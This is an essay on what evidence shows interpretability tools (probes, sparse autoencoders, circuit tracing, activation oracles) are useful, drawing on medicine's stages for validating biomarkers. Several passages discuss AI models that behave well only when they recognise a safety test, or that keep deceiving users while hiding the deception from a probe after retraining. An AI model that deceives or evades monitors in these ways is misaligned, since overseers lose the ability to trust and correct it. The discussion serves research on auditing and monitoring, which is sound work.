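# What counts as evidence that interpretability methods are practically useful

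## Interpretability tools and the problem with chosen examples

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses a model's internal computation to explain, read or alter its behaviour. Most testing of AI models is black-box, meaning that the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. Interpretability methods are usually white-box, meaning that they need access to the numbers inside the model. One reason to want that access is that a model may behave well only because it recognises a safety test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this possibility among the limits of black-box testing. Many studies are based on the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms leads directly to safer systems, which hardly anyone has tested, according to the survey.

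Some company research teams have begun to favour interpretability work with more direct practical benefits. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress empirically. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar move at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both changes raise the question of what evidence would show that an interpretability tool is useful in practice.

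### What the tools take in and give back

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations represent what the model has computed about the text so far, and the next layer takes them as input. People can't interpret the raw numbers by looking at them, so interpretability tools convert them into a readout, such as a score, a list of features, a heat map or a sentence.

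An attribution map scores each part of a single input by how much it influenced the model's output. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. One common method calculates how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. The map shows which parts of the input were influential, but not what the model did with them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests. Training fits one weight to each number in the activation. For a new activation *h*, the probe computes the weighted sum *w·h + b* and converts it into a score for the property. High accuracy means that a weighted sum can recover the property from the activations, but the model itself may never use that information.

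A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labelled data. It learns a large dictionary of features and represents each activation using only a few of them. Training balances reconstructing the activation accurately against keeping few features active. In the standard form, the SAE minimises ‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *h* is the activation, *z* holds the strengths of the features, *D*(*z*) is the reconstructed activation and λ sets the penalty on feature activity. A person or another language model then labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

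Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. To find the direction, researchers often run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. After steering, the researcher has to measure how the behaviour changed.

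Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a model's computation step by step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million features replace many of the model's own neurons. For a given prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how they influence one another. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Because the graph describes the stand-in, the researchers also intervened on the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

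Two newer tools describe activations in words. One is an activation oracle, a language model that takes activations and a question as input and answers in text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play the game Taboo, in which it must lead the user to a secret word without saying it. Given the model's activations and a question about the word, the oracle answers "tree".

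A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without needing a question. One language model turns an activation into a short passage of text, and a second rebuilds the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't require the passage to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the passages often contain false details. If the input text is about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king the text never mentions, though it usually gets the general theme right.

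### Downstream tasks

A downstream task is one whose goal a person can state without mentioning interpretability, such as "make the model more honest." Someone could attempt this by rewriting the model's instructions or training it on honest answers, and could measure success by counting false statements. "Find the circuit for honesty" is not a downstream task, because only an interpretability method could count as doing it. Even a good diagram of the circuit would not show that anyone can now make the model lie less.

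Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They separate insights, which are findings about a model, from actions, which are decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability and that people would not otherwise have made. They grade research by how concretely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. A closing remark that a result "could inform safety research" ranks lowest on concreteness. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

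Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued for downstream tasks because they address two worries about any interpretability finding. The first is that the finding may be illusory, meaning that it seems to be about the model but reflects something else. Some heat maps, for example, look just as convincing when the network's weights are random. The second is that the finding may be true but unimportant. Marks gives the hypothetical example of a numerical quirk that makes a model's internal representation of one phrase larger than it should be by a factor of 1.00001, which nobody could put to use. A finding can also be unimportant because the goal is so far off that one more true fact barely helps. Marks compares this to neuroscience, which has taught people a good deal about the brain but, as far as Marks knows, has not produced a truth serum that works better than alcohol.

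Success at a downstream task is evidence that a finding is neither illusory nor trivial, provided that the tool beats the best simpler method in a fair comparison. An illusory finding should fail when someone relies on it, and a trivial one should make no difference to the result. Marks accepts toy problems as downstream tasks. That is reasonable for checking that an insight is real, but success on a toy problem is much weaker evidence that the tool will help with the problems developers have.

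### Why a chosen example is weak evidence

Papers often introduce a tool through a striking example, but such an example may establish little. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features and has learned nothing of interest, but 1% of its features look meaningful by chance because the passages that activate them happen to share a theme. The researcher has about 100 good-looking features to choose from, and a paper has room for perhaps ten. If the SAE instead works and half of its features are meaningful, the researcher has about 5,000 to choose from, but the paper still shows ten. A reader who sees only those ten cannot tell whether the SAE works.

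A random sample of features would distinguish the working SAE from the worthless one. In a sample of 50, the working SAE would yield about 25 meaningful features. The worthless SAE would yield none or one in most samples, and five or more only about once in 7,000. The evidence is therefore the proportion of features that are meaningful, which chosen examples don't show. In practice, nobody knows the chance rate beforehand, and researchers have more to choose from than the features in one dictionary, since they can also try different prompts, layers and training runs and keep the best result.

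Neuroscientists ran into this problem in 2009, when a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many places in the fish's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some that appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on a language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold, even though the model had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests removes that result, but it doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well, which the paper describes as the deeper problem.

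Chosen examples mislead less severely when a tool works some of the time. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 Taboo models, each with its own secret word. In the main test, which fed the oracle activations from the whole prompt, it named the right word 21% of the time. (Activations from a single token gave better results.) That is a real advance over the 4% achieved by the best earlier interpretability method, but readers couldn't infer that rate from the illustration with "tree".

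Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose their examples. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as successes and a biased sample. In one well-known case, features for the rhyme word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line of a couplet. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The one-quarter figure is a rough estimate based on their own judgement of what was satisfying, but it is still more informative than another example would be.

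Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies as existence proofs. This holds for a narrow claim, since one well-tested case can establish that a mechanism operates in a model at least once. Swapping Texas for California was a proper test because the model could have gone on answering "Austin". But hand-picked successes cannot show how often the mechanism operates or how often the tool would find it. Lindsey and colleagues also argue that qualitative investigation is the best way to judge a method, much as a microscope is judged by its discoveries. That may be a fair standard for a scientific instrument, but it suits a safety check badly, because what the check misses matters as much as what it finds.

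### What a study would have to report

To weigh an example, a reader needs to know how many features, prompts or models the researchers examined, how they chose the example (such as by random draw or from the ten highest scores), and what failures they found. Much published work leaves this out. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's evaluation problems and note that papers may omit negative results, failure cases and coverage (the share of inputs for which an explanation holds). They recommend that researchers specify the behaviours of interest and the criteria for success at the start, then report failures and unexplained behaviour alongside the favourable numbers.

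Researchers have to state their rule for choosing examples in advance, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that tell a person what change to an input would have changed a model's decision, such as how much more income would have secured a loan. Many such explanations can be correct for the same decision, so whoever provides one can choose a flattering one. The paper finds that cherry-picked explanations can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even to an outsider with extensive access. Rerunning the stated procedure does not help much either, because getting the same result does not prove that anyone originally followed the procedure or that no one discarded alternatives. The study does not cover SAE features or attribution graphs, but those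 offer at least as much choice. Psychologists faced a similar problem during their replication crisis, and one of their remedies was to register the analysis before collecting the data.

### Three claims about usefulness

Even when a paper reports all its results, readers still have to work out what the numbers are evidence for. People who call a tool useful may mean that it reveals something true about a model, that it can do a task, or that people are better off using it than not. Authors often treat these claims as one, although any of them can be true when another is false.

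A probe can correctly report information in a model's activations that has no effect on the model's behaviour, and no decision follows from that report. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set a scientific standard for claims of truth: they must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

A tool can also do a task without revealing as much about the model as it seems to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. Even correct answers are then not evidence that the oracle has read anything beyond the text from the model's internal state.

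Finally, a tool can give true readouts and do its task without benefiting the people who use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress in NLA training with tests such as inferring facts about a user, but concede that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all of them. They therefore use these tests to compare NLAs with one another, and examine practical value separately in an audit of a deliberately misaligned model. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so users would be better off with a method that gave the same answers using less computation. Showing that a tool helps requires comparing decisions made with it to decisions made without it.

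Research on interpretability tools can be sorted by the kind of claim it tests, as medicine does when validating biomarkers. Some experiments run a tool on networks with random weights or known contents to check that the readout depends on what the network has learned. Others test whether a readout tracks a behaviour such as deception in the cases where someone would rely on it. Benchmark studies compare tools with simpler methods on practical tasks. In auditing experiments, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether investigators find it. Trials with human users measure whether people make better decisions with a tool's output than without it. Developers also publish case reports from investigations of real models, and some have released figures from monitors in daily use.

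## How medicine tests whether a biomarker is useful

A biomarker is a measurable characteristic of the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that indicates a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. Researchers report thousands of candidate biomarkers every year, but very few reach routine use, according to *Analytical Methods for Fluid Biomarkers in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Agnello, Dominici and colleagues, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) maintain a shared glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016). Under its definition, a biomarker is not a measure of how a person feels, functions or survives. Patients care about those outcomes, so researchers have to show separately that measuring the biomarker improves them.

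Evaluators test a biomarker's usefulness in stages, and many take the stage names from ACCE, a scheme for judging genetic tests. The letters stand for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the scheme in the early 2000s, and most of the 29 assessment frameworks covered in *Time to Align*, a paper on genetic testing, build on it. The CDC's guide, *Introduction to ACCE*, breaks the scheme into 44 questions. Evaluators settle the first seven, which concern the disorder and the setting, before moving on to the rest.

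The FDA and NIH similarly require a "context of use", a full statement of how people will use a tool and for what purpose. In *From Biomarker Measurement to Clinical Utility*, Faviou, Economidou and colleagues (2026) reviewed six established biomarkers and concluded that the usefulness of each depends on its context. A claim of usefulness has to name the patients, the decision, the action that follows and the alternative.

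One of the six is D-dimer, a fragment that dissolving blood clots release. Its level also rises with age, infection, pregnancy and many other conditions, so a high result is weak evidence of a clot. A low result, however, lets doctors rule out a clot in the lungs without a scan, unless the patient's symptoms already make one likely. The conventional cutoff was 500 micrograms per litre for everyone. In the ADJUST-PE study, doctors instead set the cutoff for patients aged 50 and over at 10 times their age, which gives 800 for an 80-year-old. This raised the share of patients aged 75 and over in whom doctors could rule out a clot with D-dimer from 6.4% to 29.7%, with no additional missed clots. The laboratory test was unchanged, so the gain came from a better rule for acting on its result.

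### Analytical validity

An assay has analytical validity if it measures the substance accurately and gives the same result when a laboratory repeats it. Laboratories usually check this on samples with known contents. They run each sample several times, send it to other laboratories, and vary conditions such as temperature and storage time. They also count how often the assay gives no usable result.

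Even widely used assays can give inconsistent results. Agnello and colleagues describe a study of spinal fluid in which a second analysis moved 26% of subjects between "normal" and "abnormal" on one protein marker for Alzheimer's disease, and 29% on another. Differences between batches of the test kit were a major cause. *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* (Masucci, Cesano and colleagues, 2016) notes that different assays for PD-L1, a protein that doctors measure to choose patients for certain cancer drugs, may also give different results on the same tumour sample, even when laboratories follow the manufacturers' instructions.

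An accurate assay may still miss most of the people it is meant to find. Palomaki, McClain and Haddow (2005), in *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests*, applied the scheme to cystic fibrosis screening that aims to find couples in which both partners carry a mutation. Laboratories correctly identified about 98% of samples with a mutation and 99.7% of samples without one. Yet the recommended panel of mutations would have detected 78% of non-Hispanic white carrier couples and only 42% of African American ones, because it left out many of the mutations that people carry.

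### Clinical validity

A result has clinical validity if it tracks the condition of interest in the people who will take the test. Researchers compare people who have the condition with people who don't. They report sensitivity, which is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity, which is the share of people without it who test negative. (How far a doctor can trust a positive result also depends on how common the condition is.)

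These figures depend heavily on which cases the researchers choose. *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) sets out five phases of study, with cases that become closer to those found in real screening. In phase 1, researchers compare tumours with normal tissue to find leads. They may measure thousands of genes, and some will seem to distinguish the two by chance, so Pepe and colleagues advise a confirmatory study on new specimens. In phase 2, researchers develop a test on blood or another easily collected sample and try it on people with and without diagnosed cancer. Because the patients are already ill, phase 2 cannot show that the test detects cancer early.

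In phase 3, researchers use stored samples from people who seemed healthy when they gave the samples but later developed cancer. In phase 4, they screen people and investigate everyone who tests positive. Phase 5 is a randomised trial of whether screening reduces deaths, so it is a study of utility.

Pepe and colleagues illustrate phase 3 with PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. They set the cutoff so that 5% of men without cancer tested positive. The test then caught roughly 80% of cancers at the time of diagnosis, but only 60% in samples taken two years earlier and 40% in those taken four years earlier. A study of only men who were already diagnosed would have produced just the 80% figure, which is the least relevant of the three to screening.

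Knowing who has the condition can also distort a study. *Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker* (2008) describes a design that guards against this. Researchers collect specimens from a relevant group of people before anyone knows who will develop the condition. They later select cases and controls at random, and laboratory staff run the assay without knowing which specimens came from cases.

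Even phase 4 studies cannot measure a test's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects. Doctors cannot ethically biopsy people who test negative, so nobody learns how many cancers the test missed. Researchers can still report how many of the people who tested positive had cancer and how many did not.

An accurate test may also fail to help anyone, because doctors already knew what it shows or have no effective response. Faviou and colleagues review the case of a more sensitive assay for troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. In the High-STEACS trial, the new assay reclassified 1,771 of 10,360 patients with heart injury. In the phase before hospitals acted on the new results, 15% of the reclassified patients had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 12% in the phase when hospitals did act on them. The difference was not statistically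 significant. Only about a third of the reclassified patients had the kind of heart attack that doctors were looking for.

### Clinical utility

A test has clinical utility if patients do better when doctors use it than when they don't. The standard way to check this is a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with the test or to current care and compares their outcomes.

Official definitions of a useful biomarker differ in how much they require. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group accepts either a net improvement in health or "useful information" about diagnosis, treatment or prevention. Faviou and colleagues require that the result change a decision and lead to better care, with an acceptable balance of benefit, harm and cost. The stricter definition is the better model for interpretability, because almost any valid readout gives somebody useful information.

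A test can meet the stricter version without saving lives. C-reactive protein (CRP) is an old, cheap and nonspecific marker of inflammation that helps family doctors decide whether a patient with a cough needs antibiotics. Across 13 studies with 9,844 participants, doctors prescribed antibiotics immediately to 51.4% of patients under usual care and 38.2% with the test, and patients recovered about equally well. However, 13.5% of tested patients came back within 30 days, compared with 9.7% under usual care, and this drawback has to be weighed against the reduction in prescriptions.

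A successful trial supports one way of using the test in one kind of setting. In a 2024 French trial of CRP testing, the groups differed by only 4.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The benefit also depends on which decision the result guides. Intensive care doctors shorten antibiotic treatment by about two days when they use procalcitonin, another blood marker of infection, to decide when to stop. Using it to decide when to intensify treatment had no such benefit and sometimes added to the burden on patients.

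Trials that test whether a biomarker is useful are expensive when the outcome is rare. Pepe and colleagues calculate that researchers would need to observe 650 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths from a cancer. Few people die of any one cancer in a given year, so researchers have to enrol a very large number of people and follow them for a long time.

### Surveillance

Surveillance means continuing to measure a test's performance after the test enters routine use. *Introduction to ACCE* places it under clinical utility, with one question about long-term monitoring and another about guidelines for evaluating a programme. It is a separate stage here because performance can change when patients, equipment or staff change. The usual method is to record test results and link them to patients' later outcomes, including those of patients who tested negative.

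A benefit that researchers saw elsewhere can also disappear under routine conditions. In one trial with more than 31,000 patients, a quick troponin pathway for ruling out heart attacks cut the average hospital stay from 10.1 to 6.8 hours. In a 2026 trial, hospitals did not discharge significantly more patients within four hours when they used a one-hour pathway instead of a three-hour one. The investigators attributed much of the delay to slow central laboratories.

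Surveillance data rarely show that the test caused an improvement, because everyone now receives it, so there is no comparison group. Sometimes the data don't exist, as with the cystic fibrosis carrier screening that US professional bodies introduced in 2001. Palomaki and colleagues later found that evaluators lacked both the methods and the data to assess its impact. Privacy regulations and payment arrangements had made the key information hard to collect.

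### Earlier detection without fewer deaths

Screening for ovarian cancer seemed likely to save lives by finding the disease earlier. More than 90% of women diagnosed at stage I survive, but most women are diagnosed at stage III or IV, when five-year survival is 27% and 13% respectively.

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) tested that reasoning on 202,562 women aged 50 to 74. A computer assigned 50,625 of them to yearly blood tests for CA-125, a protein that often rises with the disease. An algorithm looked for increases over time, and women with worrying results had an ultrasound scan. Another 50,623 women had yearly ultrasound scans instead, and 101,314 had no screening. Screening ended in 2011. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports results after a median follow-up of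 16.3 years.

The blood tests led to earlier diagnosis. Compared with no screening, the rate of stage I cancer was 47.2% higher and the rate of stage IV cancer was 24.5% lower. Yet ovarian or tubal cancer killed 296 women in the blood-test group, or 58 per 10,000, against 61 per 10,000 in the unscreened group, a difference well within chance (p = 0.58). Ultrasound screening did no better. A 2016 analysis had found 20% fewer deaths in one pre-specified subset of the blood-test group, according to *Next steps in the early detection of ovarian cancer*, but longer follow-up did not confirm a benefit.

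Menon and colleagues offer two explanations. First, most women with the disease are diagnosed at stage III, and screening hardly changed the number of stage III diagnoses, so diagnoses at stages III and IV together fell by only about 10%. Second, the cancers that screening caught at an earlier stage were probably too aggressive for early treatment to stop. Among women with stage I disease, 14.8% died of it in the blood-test group, compared with 9.4% in the unscreened group. Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, often explains such results in other trials, but it is less likely here because the total number of cancers did not rise significantly.

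Screening also does harm. Faviou and colleagues report that in an American trial of 78,216 women, 1,080 women without ovarian cancer had surgery after a false-positive result, and 163 of them had at least one serious complication. Ovarian cancer killed 118 women in the screened group and 100 in the other group.

### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that researchers measure in a trial instead of how patients feel, function or survive, because they expect it to predict those outcomes. Using one saves time and money, since a blood level may change in weeks while deaths take years to accumulate. But if the expectation is wrong, a harmful treatment can look like a success.

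The best-known example concerns extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Survivors who have many of them are more likely to die, so doctors reasoned that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. The drugs suppressed the beats well. In a 1983 study that *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* cites as the rationale for treatment, a single dose of flecainide suppressed them in all 35 patients.

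The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) measured deaths. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Before randomisation, doctors checked that a drug could suppress the extra beats in each patient, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate. They then assigned 755 patients to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on placebo (3.5%) had died, NEJM Journal Watch reported. Disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs early.

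A simple equation shows where the reasoning failed. Suppose a treatment changes the marker by *a*, each unit of change in the marker changes the risk of death by *b*, and the treatment changes that risk by *c* through other routes. Its total effect on the risk is then *ab* + *c*. The 1983 study measured *a*. The link between extra beats and death in untreated patients suggested a value for *b*, but damaged heart muscle could have caused both, so the true *b* might be close to zero. Nobody had measured *c*, and in CAST the total effect was harmful.

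Often, using a biomarker to guide treatment simply doesn't improve outcomes. The GUIDE-IT trial compared usual care for heart failure with treatment adjusted to bring NT-proBNP, a strong predictor of bad outcomes, below a target. The trial stopped after 894 patients because it had little prospect of showing a benefit. In both groups, 37% of patients had died of cardiovascular disease or been hospitalized for heart failure.

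Regulators therefore grade surrogates by the evidence behind them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a surrogate "candidate" while researchers are still evaluating it, "reasonably likely" when it has a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and "validated" when clinical data strongly support the claim that changing it predicts a specific benefit. Alzheimer's disease has no fully validated surrogate, according to *The roles of biomarkers in Alzheimer's disease clinical trials* (Cummings, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). But the FDA accepts a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, as grounds for accelerated approval, though it has required manufacturers to run trials afterward to confirm the benefit.

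A biomarker is validated only for a stated outcome, type of treatment and population, as *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* explains. Negative results are limited in the same way. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for extending the CAST result to patients with other heart conditions, for whom they had no direct data.

### The stages applied to AI models

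The medical scheme applies fairly directly to interpretability. The example in the table is a linear probe that engineers run on a new model to decide whether it is safe to release.

| Medicine | AI models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Model | A chat model awaiting release |
| Assay | Interpretability tool | A linear probe for deception |
| Test result | Readout | The probe's score on each answer |
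| Condition | Behaviour or internal state | The model deceives users |
| Clinician | Auditor or engineer | The engineer who decides on release or retraining |
| Current care | Best black-box baseline on the same budget | Reviewers reading the model's answers |
| Outcome | Problem fixed or harm avoided | Fewer deceived users after release |
| Harm from a false positive | Cost of a false alarm | Needless retraining that makes the model worse |
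| Surrogate endpoint | Reconstruction error, automated explanation score | A lower probe score after retraining |

SAE training directly reduces reconstruction error. An automated explanation score measures how well a language model can predict where a feature will be active from the feature's label. Both metrics take little compute, and researchers can improve them quickly, but neither corresponds to anything a user of the model would notice. In regulatory terms, they are candidate surrogates. To validate one, researchers would have to show, across many tools, that improving it also improves results on downstream tasks.

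An audit that finds a flaw before release is like a stage I diagnosis in the ovarian cancer trial. The audit prevents harm only if engineers can remove the flaw or the company is willing to delay the release.

### Where models differ from patients

Analytical validity is much easier to study in AI models than in medicine, because developers can copy a model exactly and rerun it on the same input. They can also train a behaviour into a model to check whether an interpretability tool detects it. A medical laboratory can prepare a blood sample with known contents, but a doctor cannot give a patient a disease to check a test. Interpretability researchers can also run the tool on a network with random weights, which serves as a blank sample.

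Being able to copy a model also makes utility trials easier to run. Two groups of auditors, one with the tool and one without, can work on identical copies, which removes the variation that differences between patients add to a medical trial. Researchers can also run a model many thousands of times to observe a rare behaviour, whereas a cancer trial has to wait years for its 650 deaths. But human auditors still vary in skill, and someone who has already found a flaw can't search for it again without knowing the answer.

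Extra runs on each model do not make up for the small number of frontier models. Trials that randomise whole hospitals have the same problem, because patients in one hospital tend to resemble one another. If researchers test *n* models with *m* runs each, and a fraction ρ of the variation in results comes from differences between models, the data are equivalent to only *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent runs. With five models, 1,000 runs each and ρ = 0.1, the 5,000 runs are equivalent to about 50. Ten times as many runs per model would still be equivalent to about 50. This limits any claim that a tool works on frontier models in general, but it doesn't matter to a developer who wants to know about one particular model.

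New model releases weaken clinical validity further, because each is in effect a new population. The cystic fibrosis panel lost almost half its sensitivity between two groups of people with the same disease, and two generations of a model may differ more than those groups did. Probes and SAEs depend on the activations of a particular model, so developers usually have to train new ones for each release and check their analytical validity again. A utility trial may also end after its model has been replaced. UKCTOCS took about 20 years, and companies replace models within months. Researchers can partly address this by testing the procedure for building a tool on several successive releases, because the procedure outlasts any one model. They also have to rely on surveillance more than medicine does.

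Clinical validity is also harder to establish without a reference standard. Doctors could once confirm Alzheimer's disease only by examining the brain after death, but researchers could later check new tests against those examinations. Interpretability researchers often have a comparable record of a model's behaviour, such as whether it gave a false answer. It is much harder to establish whether a model privately represents a conversation as a test, because the available checks are mostly other interpretability tools and the model's own account, which could all be wrong together. Researchers can train a known state into a model, but it may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally, much as diagnosed cancer is easier to detect than cancer four years before diagnosis. This is less of a problem for measuring utility, because a trial can count how many flaws are fixed without knowing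 the model's true internal state.

Training creates a problem closer to the one in CAST. A developer who sees a high deception score may retrain the model until the score falls. The model may then be more honest, or it may deceive users just as often while representing the deception in a way the probe cannot detect. Training for other purposes can accidentally change the representation in the same way, so a probe that was valid before training may be invalid afterwards. Because a falling score would look like success whether or not the model had become more honest, developers need to measure deception itself after each round of training, or keep a second tool that they never use to guide training.

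## Tests of whether a tool measures what it claims

Researchers can check an interpretability tool's analytical validity much as laboratories check an assay, by testing blank samples and samples with known contents, and by repeating runs. They can also alter the model component that a readout describes and see whether the model's output changes as the readout implies, which laboratories can't do with a blood sample.

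### Networks that have learned nothing

A tool meant to show what a network has learned should give a different result when that learning is absent. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested attribution maps for image classifiers this way. In one test, they progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random values. In another, they trained networks on random labels, which left no real information about the classes to learn. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) recounts that these tests exposed methods whose maps depended only on the input image. Such a map may look convincing because it picks out the objects in a photograph, but it cannot show what the network learned.

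This control can only disqualify a method. A map that changes with the weights depends on the network in some way, but it may still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label and then used it to judge which highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. In the larger models, these judgments scored similarly for trained and random networks. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each input word with new random noise every time it appeared.

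A random network still passes its input along in scrambled form. Different words produce different activations, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to one word. A label naming that word is accurate and deserves its high score, but the score is not evidence that the network computes anything interesting. A simple count of how many different words activate each feature was better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks, but still responded to only one or a few in random networks.

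Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. The researchers froze the decoder at random values in one baseline and the encoder in another. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, they let each decoder direction move during training only within a fixed angle of its random starting point. In the main comparison, baselines scored 0.87 on explanation quality (ordinary SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 on detecting a concept (0.72 for ordinary SAEs), and 0.73 on editing facts, such as which country a city is in (0.72 for ordinary SAEs).

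The baselines are less random than those numbers suggest. The one that matches on editing is the soft-frozen version, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so up to 36% of each direction's squared length can still be learned (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). Fully frozen directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, so learning the directions does help. Still, the standard scores are weak evidence that the model uses any particular feature, because the dictionaries had at least 73,728 features, and in a dictionary that size some will line up with a concept by chance.

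Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known contents. They made each activation by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and they gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all directions were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The three other designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions; one found only 3. When some directions were much more common than others, as tends to happen in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%. Almost all the directions recovered in this second test were the most common ones, so an auditor using SAEs to look for a rare behaviour might miss it.

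Nobody knows how closely the artificial data resemble a language model, which is a weakness of this test. The directions were independent, whereas concepts in real text tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues reply that a more realistic setting would only be harder. That seems likely, but a user still can't infer what share of a real model's features an SAE has missed.

### Repeat runs and rival methods

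Researchers can check whether an SAE's features are repeatable by training a second SAE on the same activations and changing only the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with its best match in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

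Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its match in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept therefore has weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because another training run might have produced one.

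Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, though the dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and the matching rule was looser. Most features appeared in either nearly every run or hardly any. The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The labels of the unstable features mostly described surface patterns such as parts of words.

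As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs mainly from features that recurred across runs, and these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. Training several SAEs and keeping the recurring features is a practical remedy, although a feature can recur because of the training data or the shape of the network without affecting the model's behaviour.

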